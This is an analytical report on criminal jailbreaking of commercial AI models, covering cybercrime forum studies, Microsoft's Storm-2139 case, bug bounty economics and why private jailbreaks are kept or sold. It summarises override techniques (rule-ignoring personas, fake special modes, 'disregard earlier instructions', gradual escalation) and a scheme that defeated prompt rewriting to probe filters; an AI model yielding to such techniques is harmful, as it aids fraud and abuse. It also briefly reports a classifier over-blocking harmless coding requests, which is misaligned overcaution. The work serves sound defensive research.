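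People were therefore keeping jailbreaks quiet in 2023 even when they gave them away, because they understood that publicity would lead to a fix. The secrecy was weak, though, since the researchers found all six servers through a public directory, and an OpenAI employee could have joined them the same way. The secrecy also ended after a few months, as one might expect when it depended on every member keeping a promise.

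The true delay may be longer than these figures suggest. It can't be measured for prompts that never left their server, and the collection excludes any server the researchers didn't find. Less exposure may also help a jailbreak keep working, but the evidence is weak. Three prompts from the smaller families still worked more than 80% of the time after the November change, and two of them came from Discord. Discord supplied a third of all the jailbreaks in the collection, so this could easily be chance.

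From September 2023, websites supplied about three-quarters of newly shared jailbreaks. Users there had begun to package a prompt with a model and release them as a service, which makes the prompt harder for outsiders to read, even when the service is free and easy to find.

### What criminals say on their own forums

Studies of cybercrime forums are more direct evidence, because people who share jailbreaks on Reddit are not necessarily criminals. For *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs*, published in November 2023, Sophos searched four prominent forums and marketplaces for discussions of AI. It found several products that imitated WormGPT and FraudGPT, and considerable scepticism about them. When Sophos returned a year later for *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)*, many criminals were still sceptical, although attitudes had shifted slightly.

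In the largest study, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 AI-related threads that began between November 2022 and December 2025. Two researchers analysed 3,203 of these closely, and one also read more than 20,000 further discussions. They later extended the data to July 2026 and read another 575 threads.

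Until late 2024, developers advertised supposedly custom criminal models on most of the major forums. Forum users mostly responded by asking for free access, speculating about the future of hacking and complaining that the code didn't work. The researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had succeeded with these products.

When one much-publicised chatbot left the market, people who said they were its developers complained about the media coverage and wrote that anyone could get the same results, or better ones, by using a well-known jailbreak on ChatGPT. They also said that the product ran on GPT-J, the open model reportedly behind the original WormGPT. Sellers usually have a reason to exaggerate, so this admission is more credible than their advertising. But they also had a motive to play the product down, because they were trying to escape bad publicity.

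#### Shorter lives for shared jailbreaks

By late 2024, forum members found it increasingly hard to get jailbreaks for mainstream chatbots. The ones they found usually worked for a few days or a week, compared with months in 2023. These durations are the researchers' summary of user reports, and nobody measured them the way Shen and colleagues tested their prompts. Many users turned to older jailbreaks for open-weight models, which keep working because no provider can change a model that someone has already downloaded. These models were generally slower and less capable.

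Jailbreaking was still a major concern on the forums in the first half of 2026, and the methods had become more elaborate. One user described having a stricter model continue an answer that a more permissive one had started. This takes more ingenuity than asking a chatbot to play a character, but the user explained it in a post that anyone could read. Hughes and colleagues also saw more scams, often by people pretending to resell access to Claude.

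Some interpret the short lives of jailbreaks as evidence that safeguards work, even when a determined person can get past them. Safeguards make crime with AI slower and more expensive, and it is hard to build a business on a method that stops working within a week. This is a reasonable reading of the shared jailbreaks, but it may not hold for private ones, which are harder for the provider to find and fix than a jailbreak that thousands of people can copy.

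The short lives of jailbreaks on forums could even be a sign of private use. Developers on the same forums have long sold hacking scripts while they work and given them away once they become less effective. Some people may treat jailbreaks the same way, so a prompt that lasts only a week on a forum could have been used privately for months beforehand. The "Anarchy" prompts followed a similar path in 2023. The forum data does not show how often this happens, because it does not record how long a method existed before its first public post.

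#### What the absence of discussion is worth

Hughes and colleagues found no notable discussion of complex techniques for manipulating models and no sign of a community developing malware prompts together. They argue that if criminals had made serious progress, tools, services or tutorials would normally have appeared on the forums, because criminals like to show off and AI is a popular selling point. They also review an earlier study of 160 forum threads, which found mostly attempts to jailbreak or adopt mainstream AI tools and little success for custom criminal products.

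This argument is stronger for some discoveries than for others. A criminal can charge to teach others how to write better phishing emails with AI and still use the method, but could lose a good jailbreak by teaching it, so silence about jailbreaks is less surprising. One forum user said of schemes to make money from AI-generated influencers that the few people who succeed don't want to attract attention. The researchers acknowledge that they studied forums anyone can join, and that members of closed groups may behave differently.

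Many criminals also have no jailbreak to hide because they don't use one. Most of the practical uses in the forum data were ordinary tasks that a chatbot will do for anyone, such as fixing code or writing text for websites.

### The usual pretexts

Where criminals do need a jailbreak, the methods investigators have described are mostly simple. In the earliest and most widespread family in the 2023 collection, users told ChatGPT to become a character who could ignore its rules. In other families, they claimed to have switched on a special mode, told the model to disregard its earlier instructions or put the request inside a fictional world. In late 2025, a forum user recommended starting with a harmless part of a subject and moving gradually towards the forbidden part, and compared this to social engineering, the practice of tricking people into giving up information or access.

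The hidden instructions that researchers later extracted from Xanthorox and Kriminal resemble jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues had catalogued by the end of 2023. The available descriptions of these instructions are short and may leave out something new. Still, a service that runs on a variation of a three-year-old public technique is poor evidence that criminals have secret ones.

AI companies are better placed to judge, because they can read the requests and see which ones succeeded. They publish reports on misuse but, as Hughes and colleagues point out, generally don't release the data, so an outsider has to trust the company's choice of cases and usually can't check whether a method was new. Hughes and colleagues discuss one report in which Anthropic described cyber-espionage groups that used AI coding assistants. The groups were automating widely available open-source hacking tools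 to work at a larger scale, not inventing new techniques. A published rebuttal suggested that many of their attempts failed. Spies presumably have more skill and money than the average forum member, so it is informative that they too relied on common tools. But a group can use ordinary hacking tools and still have an unusual way of getting the model to run them.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

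The most detailed public account of criminals getting past a commercial model's safeguards comes from a lawsuit filing, Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025). It gives only Microsoft's side, and most of what follows is allegation.

Storm-2139 targeted the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft rents OpenAI's models to businesses, including the image generator DALL-E. Microsoft used classifiers to check DALL-E requests and results for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Another system rewrote each request before it reached the model, partly to control how DALL-E depicted public figures. Microsoft also stored requests and images for up to 30 days and looked for patterns of abuse.

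#### How the scheme worked

In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using customers' API keys to make prohibited images. It investigated and concluded that thieves had taken the keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft said in its complaint that it does not know exactly how they got all of them. Programmers sometimes leave keys in code they publish, and thieves run software that searches for them. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says the group collected exposed credentials from public sources.

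The group had two pieces of software. One ran on the user's computer and provided a simple form for requesting images, so people who couldn't write code could use a stolen key. The other was a relay server that passed the request to Microsoft and sent the image back. The system could also remove the hidden data that identified an image as AI-generated.

A stolen key gave the group access to the service but did not remove its filters. The group's program helped users get past them. It tried to stop Microsoft's system from rewriting requests, so that the model would receive the user's original words, and it reported when the filter had rejected a request. According to Microsoft, these features and the stolen access let the group work out how to get around the filters. The group could learn from each rejected request while someone else paid for the attempts.

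Microsoft divides the people involved into three groups. Creators wrote the tools. Providers adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels, and gave detailed instructions for producing prohibited content. Users then made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. Microsoft left the images and prompts out of its court filings to avoid spreading them.

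#### The lawsuit

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. The complaint was sealed until mid-January, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025). The court also allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation.

Members of the group's online channels began guessing which of them Microsoft had sued. Some posted the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Several suspected members wrote to the lawyers to blame one another. The sender of one email claimed that a relay had more than 3,500 users, which would make the operation larger than Kriminal claimed to be, but this sender was trying to get someone else into trouble.

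In February 2025, Microsoft named four alleged developers from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. The company said it was preparing to refer members of the group to law enforcement in the United States and elsewhere.

#### Whether the method was secret

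The method evidently worked. Microsoft apparently didn't know about it before July 2024, although the complaint doesn't say when the misuse began. The case fails the last part of the test because the group let anyone download its program from a public web page and kept the source code in a public repository. The exact wordings that got past the filter may have been secret, but Microsoft withheld them, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were new.

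The jailbreak is also hard to separate from the theft. Three of the seven users in the amended complaint gained access but did not appear to make anything prohibited, so their offence did not involve a jailbreak. Microsoft also lets some trusted customers control their own filters, and others can have abuse monitoring switched off, so a thief with one of these customers' keys might have faced weaker safeguards from the start. It is unclear from the complaint whether any of the stolen keys belonged to such customers.

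### Comparable cases from 2026

Cases like this one are rare in Microsoft's records. *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* lists the company's actions against cybercrime up to June 2026, and none of the later entries describes criminals evading a model's safeguards. Two of those entries, RaccoonO365 and RedVDS, are labelled "AI abuse". Both were fraud services whose operators or customers used AI to expand phishing campaigns, choose targets or impersonate people.

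The closest match comes from July 2026, when *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) described a Russian-speaking actor called Trim who had built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. In a pentest, or penetration test, a specialist attacks a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses, but the same software can be used without permission. Three days later, *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник* (Antipov, 2026) reported that other cybercriminals had begun testing and spreading the method for getting around Claude's restrictions.

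Trim's jailbreak is a better candidate for a private method than anything in the Storm-2139 case. It supported a commercial product built on a leading company's models at a time when forum users were struggling to find jailbreaks that lasted. It could have been undisclosed for a while, depending on when Anthropic learned of it and whether Trim had invented the technique or adapted a public one. Either way, it did not stay secret for long once other criminals were sharing it.

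Other criminals have focused on getting access to AI models. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes attackers who built an AI agent that takes over exposed models. They used the hijacked models to steal passwords and other credentials and to mine cryptocurrency. The Storm-2139 case involved similar theft, but it also involved evading filters.

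### How much the caught criminals can tell us

The evidence that criminals use public jailbreaks covers more people and more years than the evidence that they use private ones. But it is biased toward criminals who are easy to catch or study, and more cases of the same kind would not remove that bias. Someone who pastes a famous jailbreak into a chatbot from a personal account is easier to catch than someone who uses a secret method sparingly through stolen accounts, and criminals who advertise are easier to study than those who don't.

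Counting the methods of caught criminals cannot show whether private jailbreaks are rare or the people who use them are rarely caught. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in five criminal users of a model has a private jailbreak, and that these users are careful enough to be only a tenth as likely to be caught. About 2% of caught users would then have a private jailbreak, so a study of 40 cases would be expected to include one. The expected result would be the same if only 2% of all criminal users had a private jailbreak and everyone was equally easy to catch.

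That is a reason to be cautious about low estimates, but it isn't evidence that private skill exists. Anyone could use the same reasoning to defend a belief in any number of hidden experts, since the better they hide, the less evidence there should be. The idea remains only a possibility unless there is some independent reason to think that criminals want private jailbreaks and can make them.

Criminals have more reason to want private jailbreaks now than they did in 2023. Free jailbreaks worked for months then, but by 2026 the ones criminals shared were failing within days. A method that lasts longer should therefore be worth more, and the 2023 evidence that criminals were content with public prompts may be out of date. But criminals can also run an uncensored model, or divide a job into requests that the provider allows. A private jailbreak is therefore worth the trouble only for someone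 who needs a leading model to do something its provider would certainly block.

Whether criminals can make such jailbreaks is harder to judge. Hughes and colleagues argue that the cybercrime underground rarely invents new techniques, because it lacks research money and the necessary skills. They say new methods of attack come mainly from universities, security companies and governments, and criminals adapt them. That fits malware better than the jailbreaks of 2023, many of which came from amateurs without a laboratory or funding. It may fit the best-protected models of 2026 quite well, since an attacker now has to get past both the model's training and separate classifiers. AISI's specialists needed six hours to defeat GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. A capable criminal could spend six hours, or even six weeks, but few people posting on open forums seem to have the specialists' skill.

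## Why would a finder keep or sell a jailbreak instead of reporting it?

Reporting a jailbreak often pays little or nothing. The large AI companies reward only a narrow range of jailbreaks, though OpenAI offers $50,000 for one especially dangerous kind. A criminal who wants to stay anonymous also can't easily claim a reward. Selling is difficult too, because a buyer can't judge a secret method without learning something about it. Someone who has a serious jailbreak and is willing to commit crimes with it may profit most by using it privately or renting out access.

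### Comparing the payoffs

The expected payoff from reporting a jailbreak is the reward multiplied by the chance of getting it. For private use, it is the monthly income multiplied by the number of months the jailbreak keeps working. For a sale, it is the price multiplied by the chance that the buyer pays. A criminal also has to subtract the chance of arrest multiplied by the loss an arrest would cause.

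Suppose a finder can get a leading model to write working malware and considers being arrested as bad as losing $100,000. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Report it | $25,000 reward × 20% chance of payment | $5,000 |
| Use it | $2,000 a month × 4 months, less a 2% chance of arrest | $6,000 |
| Sell it | $15,000 price × 50% chance of payment, less a 3% chance of arrest | $4,500 |

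Private use is worth $1,000 more than reporting, but a small change can reverse the choice. If the chance of payment for a report rises from 20% to 25%, reporting is worth $6,250 and becomes the better option. A reward above $30,000 would also make reporting worth more. So would a quicker fix, because a jailbreak that lasts three months brings in only $4,000 after accounting for the risk of arrest. Companies advertise the size of their rewards, but the odds of payment and the speed of fixes can matter as much.

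Many finders would never use a jailbreak for crime, so they choose between reporting it, publishing it and doing nothing. Others might break the law but have no way to make money from malware. A finder can also use a jailbreak for a few months and then report it, but someone else may report it first and get the reward, and a provider that stores conversations may discover the earlier misuse.

### What AI companies pay for

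OpenAI's first bounty programme paid up to $20,000 for security flaws, but OpenAI asked people to report model safety issues through a separate form. It said these issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (TechRadar, *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*). As of August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic was about to test one with invited researchers, and it later offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak.

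OpenAI's reason is still partly valid. A software bug usually sits in particular lines of code, so engineers can tell whether two reports describe the same bug and whether they have fixed it. A jailbreak exploits a gap in what a model or its filters have learned, and hundreds of different wordings may get through the same gap. A company that paid for every wording would receive many reports of the same flaw.

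One solution is to define success narrowly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required entrants to find a single prompt that made the model answer five biology questions in a new conversation without triggering moderation. Only jailbreaks in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, counted. The first person to succeed would receive $25,000, and OpenAI could give smaller awards for partial success. A jailbreak that needed a long conversation could not win the full reward, and one that only produced malware was not eligible.

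Paying only the first winner gives later finders little reason to report their jailbreaks. Someone with a different universal jailbreak might get nothing, even though OpenAI would need to fix that one too. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent. Its announcement no longer limited the reward to the first success.

OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks, although the company may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a clear fix. Anthropic also excludes them from its public security bounty. In its May 2026 policy, Anthropic asks people to email jailbreaks to the company but doesn't promise payment. It has since opened a separate channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, but didn't name a reward when it announced the channel.

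OpenAI advertises higher rewards for the best software flaws than for any jailbreak. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn a base reward of $30,000, and an exceptional one can earn $100,000 before bonuses. OpenAI does pay more for a biology jailbreak than its ordinary rate for a critical flaw. But it has no comparable public offer for jailbreaks that get ChatGPT to produce malware, which are the kind a cybercriminal would find most useful.

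Finders can also report jailbreaks to Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Its 0DIN programme pays for reports about other companies' models, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's safeguards, compared with $15,000 for extracting its parameters.

| Programme | Jailbreaks covered | Advertised reward |
|---|---|---|
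| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biology | $50,000 |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | None, with possible exceptions | None |
| Anthropic, public security bounty | None | None |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreak channel | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | No figure announced |
| Mozilla, 0DIN | Jailbreaks of many widely used models | $500–1,000 |

### The chance of getting paid

A contest in February 2025 gives some idea of what searching for jailbreaks pays. Anthropic, which ran the contest with HackerOne, invited the public to attack a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by new classifiers. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part and four teams shared $55,000. One of those teams found a universal jailbreak.

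The prizes averaged about $162 per participant, but nearly everyone won nothing. In an earlier test of the same kind of defence, Anthropic estimated that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break it, or about 16 hours each. If the contestants worked as long, they earned roughly $10 an hour on average. That is low pay for a specialist, though winners earned much more and some people entered for practice or fun.

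These odds affect whether someone starts looking for a jailbreak. Once someone has a working one, their odds depend on whether the company agrees that the finding is serious. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic had rejected a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. The company said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

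Anthropic's response is a sensible way to judge severity, and an honest finder can misjudge a jailbreak in two ways. Fable 5's safeguards send blocked requests to a less capable model, so a finder who misses the notice may think Fable 5 wrote the answer. A good jailbreaker may also lack the expertise to judge whether an answer gives real help with a weapon or a cyberattack. But Anthropic decides whether a jailbreak counts and has a commercial interest in that decision, and a finder who disagrees may have nowhere to appeal.

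Even an accepted report may not lead to a fix. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) describes the complaint of a security researcher who had found seven ways to jailbreak large language models with collaborators at Carnegie Mellon University. He reported the two that worked on Claude, and Anthropic marked both as resolved. Shortly before the company's stock market listing, he tried one again, and the same prompts still worked. He said Anthropic did not answer his further reports.

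This is only his side of the story, and an update to Claude may have reopened a flaw that Anthropic had fixed. If his account is right, though, the problem affects the payoffs of both reporting a jailbreak and keeping it. A slow or failed fix discourages reporting, because finders see no result, and gives private holders more months of use.

### Conditions attached to a report

People who report jailbreaks often have to identify themselves. OpenAI asks applicants to its biology programme for their name, affiliation and experience. Mozilla's 0DIN programme requires government photo identification before it pays, although researchers can stay anonymous in the published advisory. These are reasonable precautions for organisations that handle dangerous information and have to follow tax and sanctions law. They also deter the people a bounty programme most needs to reach, since someone who has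 been using a jailbreak for fraud is unlikely to hand over identification.

Some finders aren't allowed to sell a jailbreak to 0DIN, which excludes people in countries under US sanctions, such as Iran and North Korea, and anyone who has exploited the flaw for their own gain. Microsoft named a man from Iran as one of the alleged developers behind Storm-2139. If he lives there, he couldn't have sold a jailbreak to 0DIN.

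Confidentiality is a disadvantage even for honest researchers, because a published discovery can lead to a job, an academic paper or the respect of other specialists. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement for the GPT-5.5 contest covered prompts, findings and communications, so a finder who thought OpenAI had wrongly rejected a jailbreak could not publish the exchange to prove it. A finder could earn up to $25,000 but had to give up most of the benefits of being known for the discovery.

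The legal protection is conditional too. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against security researchers who follow its rules in good faith, but it decides who has done so. Under the rules, researchers can't demand payment as a condition of disclosure. This helps prevent extortion from passing as research, but it means the finder has to hand over the secret first and hope for a reward. The policy is written for flaws in infrastructure and code, so someone who reports a jailbreak can't be certain that the promise applies.

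Reporting a jailbreak doesn't guarantee that a researcher will keep their account. Providers suspend accounts for misuse, and a monitoring system can't easily distinguish someone testing whether a model will write ransomware from someone who wants ransomware. Losing an account matters more to a professional who relies on the model for work than to a hobbyist, who can open another.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives some security specialists less reason to look for a private jailbreak. Independent researchers and bug bounty hunters can apply, and Anthropic adjusts the safeguards on several of its models for approved users so that they can do legitimate work the models would otherwise refuse. The program doesn't help people who want to test the safeguards.

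Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that systems for reporting AI flaws lag far behind those in software security. They recommended standard report forms, broad disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers, and a shared system for sending each report to everyone affected. A shared system would be especially useful for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. A finder may now have to report to each company separately, and one company's confidentiality terms may make it harder to warn the others.

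Reporting can make the model less useful to the finder. After the Amazon report on Fable 5 led to US export controls, Anthropic suspended the model for more than two weeks. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when the model returned, its new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. Such a drastic response is unusual, but any fix may block some legitimate work. A programmer who uses a jailbreak only to avoid unnecessary refusals therefore has a reason not to report it, even without criminal intent.

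### Why a secret method is hard to sell

Suppose a seller offers a jailbreak for $15,000. The buyer wants to see it work before buying it, but if the seller reveals the prompt, the buyer can copy it without paying. If the seller refuses, the buyer has to pay for something that may not exist. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox, after Kenneth Arrow, who described the same problem for information in general.

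The seller can try to prove that the jailbreak works without revealing how. For example, the buyer might choose a forbidden request, and the seller could return the model's answer. This wouldn't prove that the answer came from the advertised model, because the seller could have gotten it from an uncensored model or written it themselves. A live demonstration on the real service would be more convincing, but the buyer could learn part of the method by watching.

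Even if a seller shows that a jailbreak works, it might be a copy of a public one, the seller might have already sold it to many other people, or the provider might fix it the next day. A buyer can run stolen software or check a stolen password, but no test can show how long a jailbreak will last.

Each new buyer also shortens the jailbreak's life. If every buyer has a 2% chance each month of exposing the method by posting it, reselling it or using it carelessly, it has a 98% chance of surviving the month with one buyer, 82% with ten and 36% with fifty. The 2% is invented, and the calculation assumes that buyers act independently, but it shows why a seller can't simply make up for a low price by selling many copies.

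A large bounty makes selling a jailbreak riskier because it gives buyers a reason to report it. A buyer could pay $500 for a biology jailbreak and try to claim OpenAI's $50,000 bounty with it. Anthropic's security bounty requires reporters to declare that the work is rightfully their own, but someone who buys from criminals may be willing to lie.

Renting access avoids some of these difficulties, because the method stays on the seller's server. A buyer can try the service for a month and leave if it doesn't work, so neither side has to trust the other with much money. The seller also earns income for as long as the jailbreak works. These advantages are probably one reason criminals sell so many chatbot subscriptions, although a subscription is also a convenient way to sell a product with no jailbreak in it.

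Renting out access to a jailbreak still risks exposing it, because customers can sometimes extract the hidden instructions and the AI provider can study and close the seller's accounts. A finder who could earn more by using the jailbreak alone is therefore better off not renting it out.

Lawful buyers can handle the problem of proof better because they have a reputation to protect. Mozilla's 0DIN program recommends that researchers first send a short summary and a list of the affected models. Within three working days, 0DIN tells them whether the flaw is in scope and how much it is likely to pay, before they decide whether to reveal the details. Mozilla could still cheat by guessing the method from the summary, but it would soon lose the trust of the researchers it depends on.

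### The cost of dishonest sellers

Criminal buyers have much weaker protection. In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), Microsoft researchers Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio examined an older version of the problem in chat channels where criminals sold stolen identities, phishing kits and access to hijacked computers. They argued that these channels were "lemon markets", in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones and the bad ones drive out the good. Other accounts had described the channels as sophisticated markets that handled large sums.

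Suppose a working jailbreak is worth $1,000 to a buyer, but half the sellers are cheats. A buyer who can't tell them apart should pay no more than $500. A seller who could make $800 by using the jailbreak privately will refuse that price and leave the market. The cheats stay because they have nothing to lose, so buyers become less likely to find an honest seller and the price falls again.

Herley and Florêncio describe cheats as a tax on every transaction. Lin and colleagues' attempts to buy criminal chatbots in 2023 give a rough idea of its size. They paid ten sellers and received seven products. If each had cost $100, they would have spent about $143 for every product delivered, and some of those barely worked. Ten purchases are too few for a reliable estimate, and researchers may be easier to cheat than experienced criminals, but the loss is large enough to lower a sensible buyer's offer.

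The theory predicts two levels of criminal activity. People with skills and reliable partners avoid losses to cheats by working together, and they make most of the profit. This leaves the open market to newcomers and the people who cheat them. Goods sold there are easy to get but hard to turn into money. For jailbreaks, this would mean the good ones circulate in small groups or never go on sale, while public forums fill up with old prompts and repackaged chatbots.

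Public forums look much as the theory predicts, but they would look the same if no good private jailbreaks existed, so the theory doesn't show that a hidden upper level exists. It does explain why poor products on open forums are weak evidence about the jailbreaks skilled criminals have. Someone with a method that brings in thousands of dollars a month has little reason to sell it for a few hundred.

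Herley and Florêncio also argued that defenders draw more people into cybercrime when they publicise exaggerated estimates of what it pays. If that holds for criminal AI, alarming reports about products like WormGPT may attract inexperienced buyers, who in turn attract more sellers with nothing to offer.

### Escrow, reputation and closed groups

Criminals have several ways to reduce cheating, including escrow, in which a third party, often a forum administrator, holds the buyer's money until the buyer confirms that the product has arrived. This works well when both sides can agree on what counts as delivery. To settle a dispute over a jailbreak, the administrator may have to test it, and then one more person knows the method. A buyer can also copy a working prompt and falsely say that it failed. If the provider fixes the jailbreak during the dispute, the administrator may never find out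 who was lying.

Reputation gives a seller who wants to stay in business a reason not to cheat, because someone with years of satisfied customers would lose future sales by cheating one of them. But that reputation belongs to an account, not a product name, because unrelated sellers can use the same name, as many have with WormGPT. A seller can also build trust with cheap, genuine products and then disappear with the money from an expensive one.

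Closed groups offer more protection because members know each other and expect to work together again. An existing member may have to vouch for a newcomer and share the blame if the newcomer cheats. Members might also trade jailbreaks for stolen accounts or a share of the profits without ever setting a price, which would leave no advertisement for an investigator to find.

Trust between criminals can break down quickly under pressure. After Microsoft sued the people behind Storm-2139, several suspected members wrote to the company's lawyers to blame others. Jailbreaks also leak from groups that face no such pressure, as those shared on Discord in 2023 did after a few months. A small group can keep a jailbreak secret longer than a forum can, but it gives up the money more customers would bring.

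### Brokers and governments as buyers

The holder of a secret jailbreak would ideally sell it to a single wealthy customer. Brokers buy software exploits and supply them to governments, but it is unclear whether anyone buys jailbreaks in the same way. Like a broker, 0DIN pays for flaws in other companies' models, but it notifies the provider and publishes the details once it decides that the flaw no longer has much effect on mainstream models.

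Governments care about jailbreaks, as the US order against Fable 5 showed, but some have less need to buy them from strangers because they employ specialists who can find them, as AISI did with GPT-5.5. In the US, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's new safeguards before the model returned. According to Anthropic, they called the safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

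A friendly government may also be able to arrange access to a powerful model directly. Poireault reports that before the US government lifted the export controls, it approved the return of Mythos 5 to organisations that operate and defend critical US infrastructure. Mythos 5 is built on the same underlying model as Fable 5. An intelligence service in a country that can't get such access would have a stronger reason to pay for a jailbreak. It could offer a high price and would want to keep the method as secret as the seller does. Such a market is therefore plausible, but a buyer's motive and money aren't evidence that it exists.

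### Finders who want something other than money

Many people who attack models don't do it mainly for money. Nanna Inie, Jonathan Stray and Leon Derczynski interviewed 28 people who try to break language models for *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023). The interviewees did it out of curiosity, for fun and out of concern about the technology, as well as for professional and social reasons. The researchers describe the work as a search for a model's limits. People did it by hand, often in teams, and experimented without a settled theory of what would work.

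The desire for recognition and concern about AI safety usually favour disclosure. A finder who wants recognition has to show the jailbreak to someone, and one who worries about safety will probably want the provider to fix it. But a finder can satisfy curiosity without telling anyone. Someone who breaks a model for fun may lose interest and never report it, especially if reporting means filling in forms for a company that may not answer. The jailbreak then stays undisclosed even though nobody meant to hide it.

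A jailbreak is harder to keep secret for long when a group works on it, because any member can publish it. But a group can develop its own rules, as the Discord users did when they asked one another not to post prompts in public.

We can't tell from the interviews how common criminal motives are. Inie and colleagues include non-malicious intent in their definition of the activity, so they studied people who attack models without meaning harm. A criminal would also be less likely to agree to an interview or to answer honestly. The study is good evidence that a small reward, public credit or a quick reply might influence a large community of potential reporters, but it provides little evidence about someone who already makes a living from a private jailbreak.

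### Why an uncensored model may be enough

A criminal who can run an uncensored model at home may not need a jailbreak. For writing a phishing email or a simple program that steals files, a jailbreak of Claude or ChatGPT may offer little that the uncensored model doesn't, so buyers probably won't pay much for it.

A jailbreak's value depends on how much more the leading model can do than the best uncensored one. Anthropic's draft scale of jailbreak severity uses a similar comparison. It starts with how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what available tools already allow. A jailbreak that adds nothing gets the lowest rating, however clever its method.

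Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021, to show that a jailbreak's severity depends on what other tools can already do. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have been severe. One that does so today rates zero, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. Similarly, a private jailbreak can lose its value without anyone fixing it, once a free model can do the same job.

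This reply is convincing for most of the crimes that investigators have seen people commit with AI, but weaker for difficult work, such as finding new flaws in well-protected software. Ciancaglini and Sancho judged that free uncensored models lagged behind commercial ones in 2025. As long as that gap remains, a jailbreak can give a skilled attacker something that no free model offers. Uncensored models probably greatly reduce demand for private jailbreaks, but the remaining demand comes from the more capable and dangerous users.

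### Would higher bounties draw out private holders?

A larger reward should persuade some people to report a jailbreak they would otherwise use or sell. The finder in the earlier example, who expects $6,000 from private use, would report the jailbreak for any reward above $30,000. An amateur with no criminal income might report it for much less.

A successful criminal is harder to persuade. If the same jailbreak earns the criminal $20,000 a month and the other invented numbers stay the same, private use is worth $78,000. With a 20% chance of payment, the reward would have to exceed $390,000, and even a guaranteed $50,000 wouldn't be enough. The criminal would also have to give their name to the company whose rules they had been breaking. Higher bounties are therefore most likely to persuade people who haven't yet turned to crime and least likely to persuade those doing the most damage.

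OpenAI doubled its biology reward, which might have shown whether more money persuades people to report jailbreaks they had been hiding, but the confidentiality agreement prevents outsiders from seeing whether reports increased. Even if they did, the additional reports could have come from honest specialists who began searching because of the money.

Attracting those new searchers may be the best reason to raise a bounty. A company doesn't have to persuade the criminal who holds a jailbreak to report it if it can pay someone else to find the same one. In the first example, private use was the holder's best choice when the jailbreak lasted four months. If extra searchers cut that to three, reporting would be the better choice, even if the holder's expected reward stayed the same. This works only if other people can find the same flaw and the provider fixes it properly after they report it.

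Larger rewards also attract bad reports, which take time to check. Anthropic already closes reports to its security bounty that contain only theoretical flaws or false alarms from automated scanners or AI. If weak reports delay replies to good ones, a bigger bounty could make prompt payment less likely and discourage some of the finders it was meant to attract.

A company could instead use some of the money to pay people who report a jailbreak shortly after someone else. Under 0DIN's rules for low-severity flaws, the second person to report one gets half the bounty and the third gets a fifth, as long as the provider and the public haven't already learned of it. This makes reporting less risky for someone who fears being too late, but it also lets three friends submit the same jailbreak and collect 170% of the bounty between them. For flaws of medium severity or higher, 0DIN divides the bounty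 between people who report within a week of the first submission, which leaves much less to gain from bringing in a friend.

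## How far does the comparison with zero-day markets hold?

People can keep software zero-days secret for years and sell them for millions of dollars. Private jailbreaks of commercial models that run on a provider's own servers probably don't last nearly as long, because the provider receives every request and can change the model for all its users at once. But nobody has measured how long a private jailbreak survives, so we can't use figures for zero-days to estimate how many jailbreaks criminals hold.

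### Who buys software exploits

An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to do something an attacker wants, such as take over a phone. Someone who finds a zero-day can report it to the software company, often for a bounty, or write an exploit and sell it to a broker, a spyware company, a government or a criminal.

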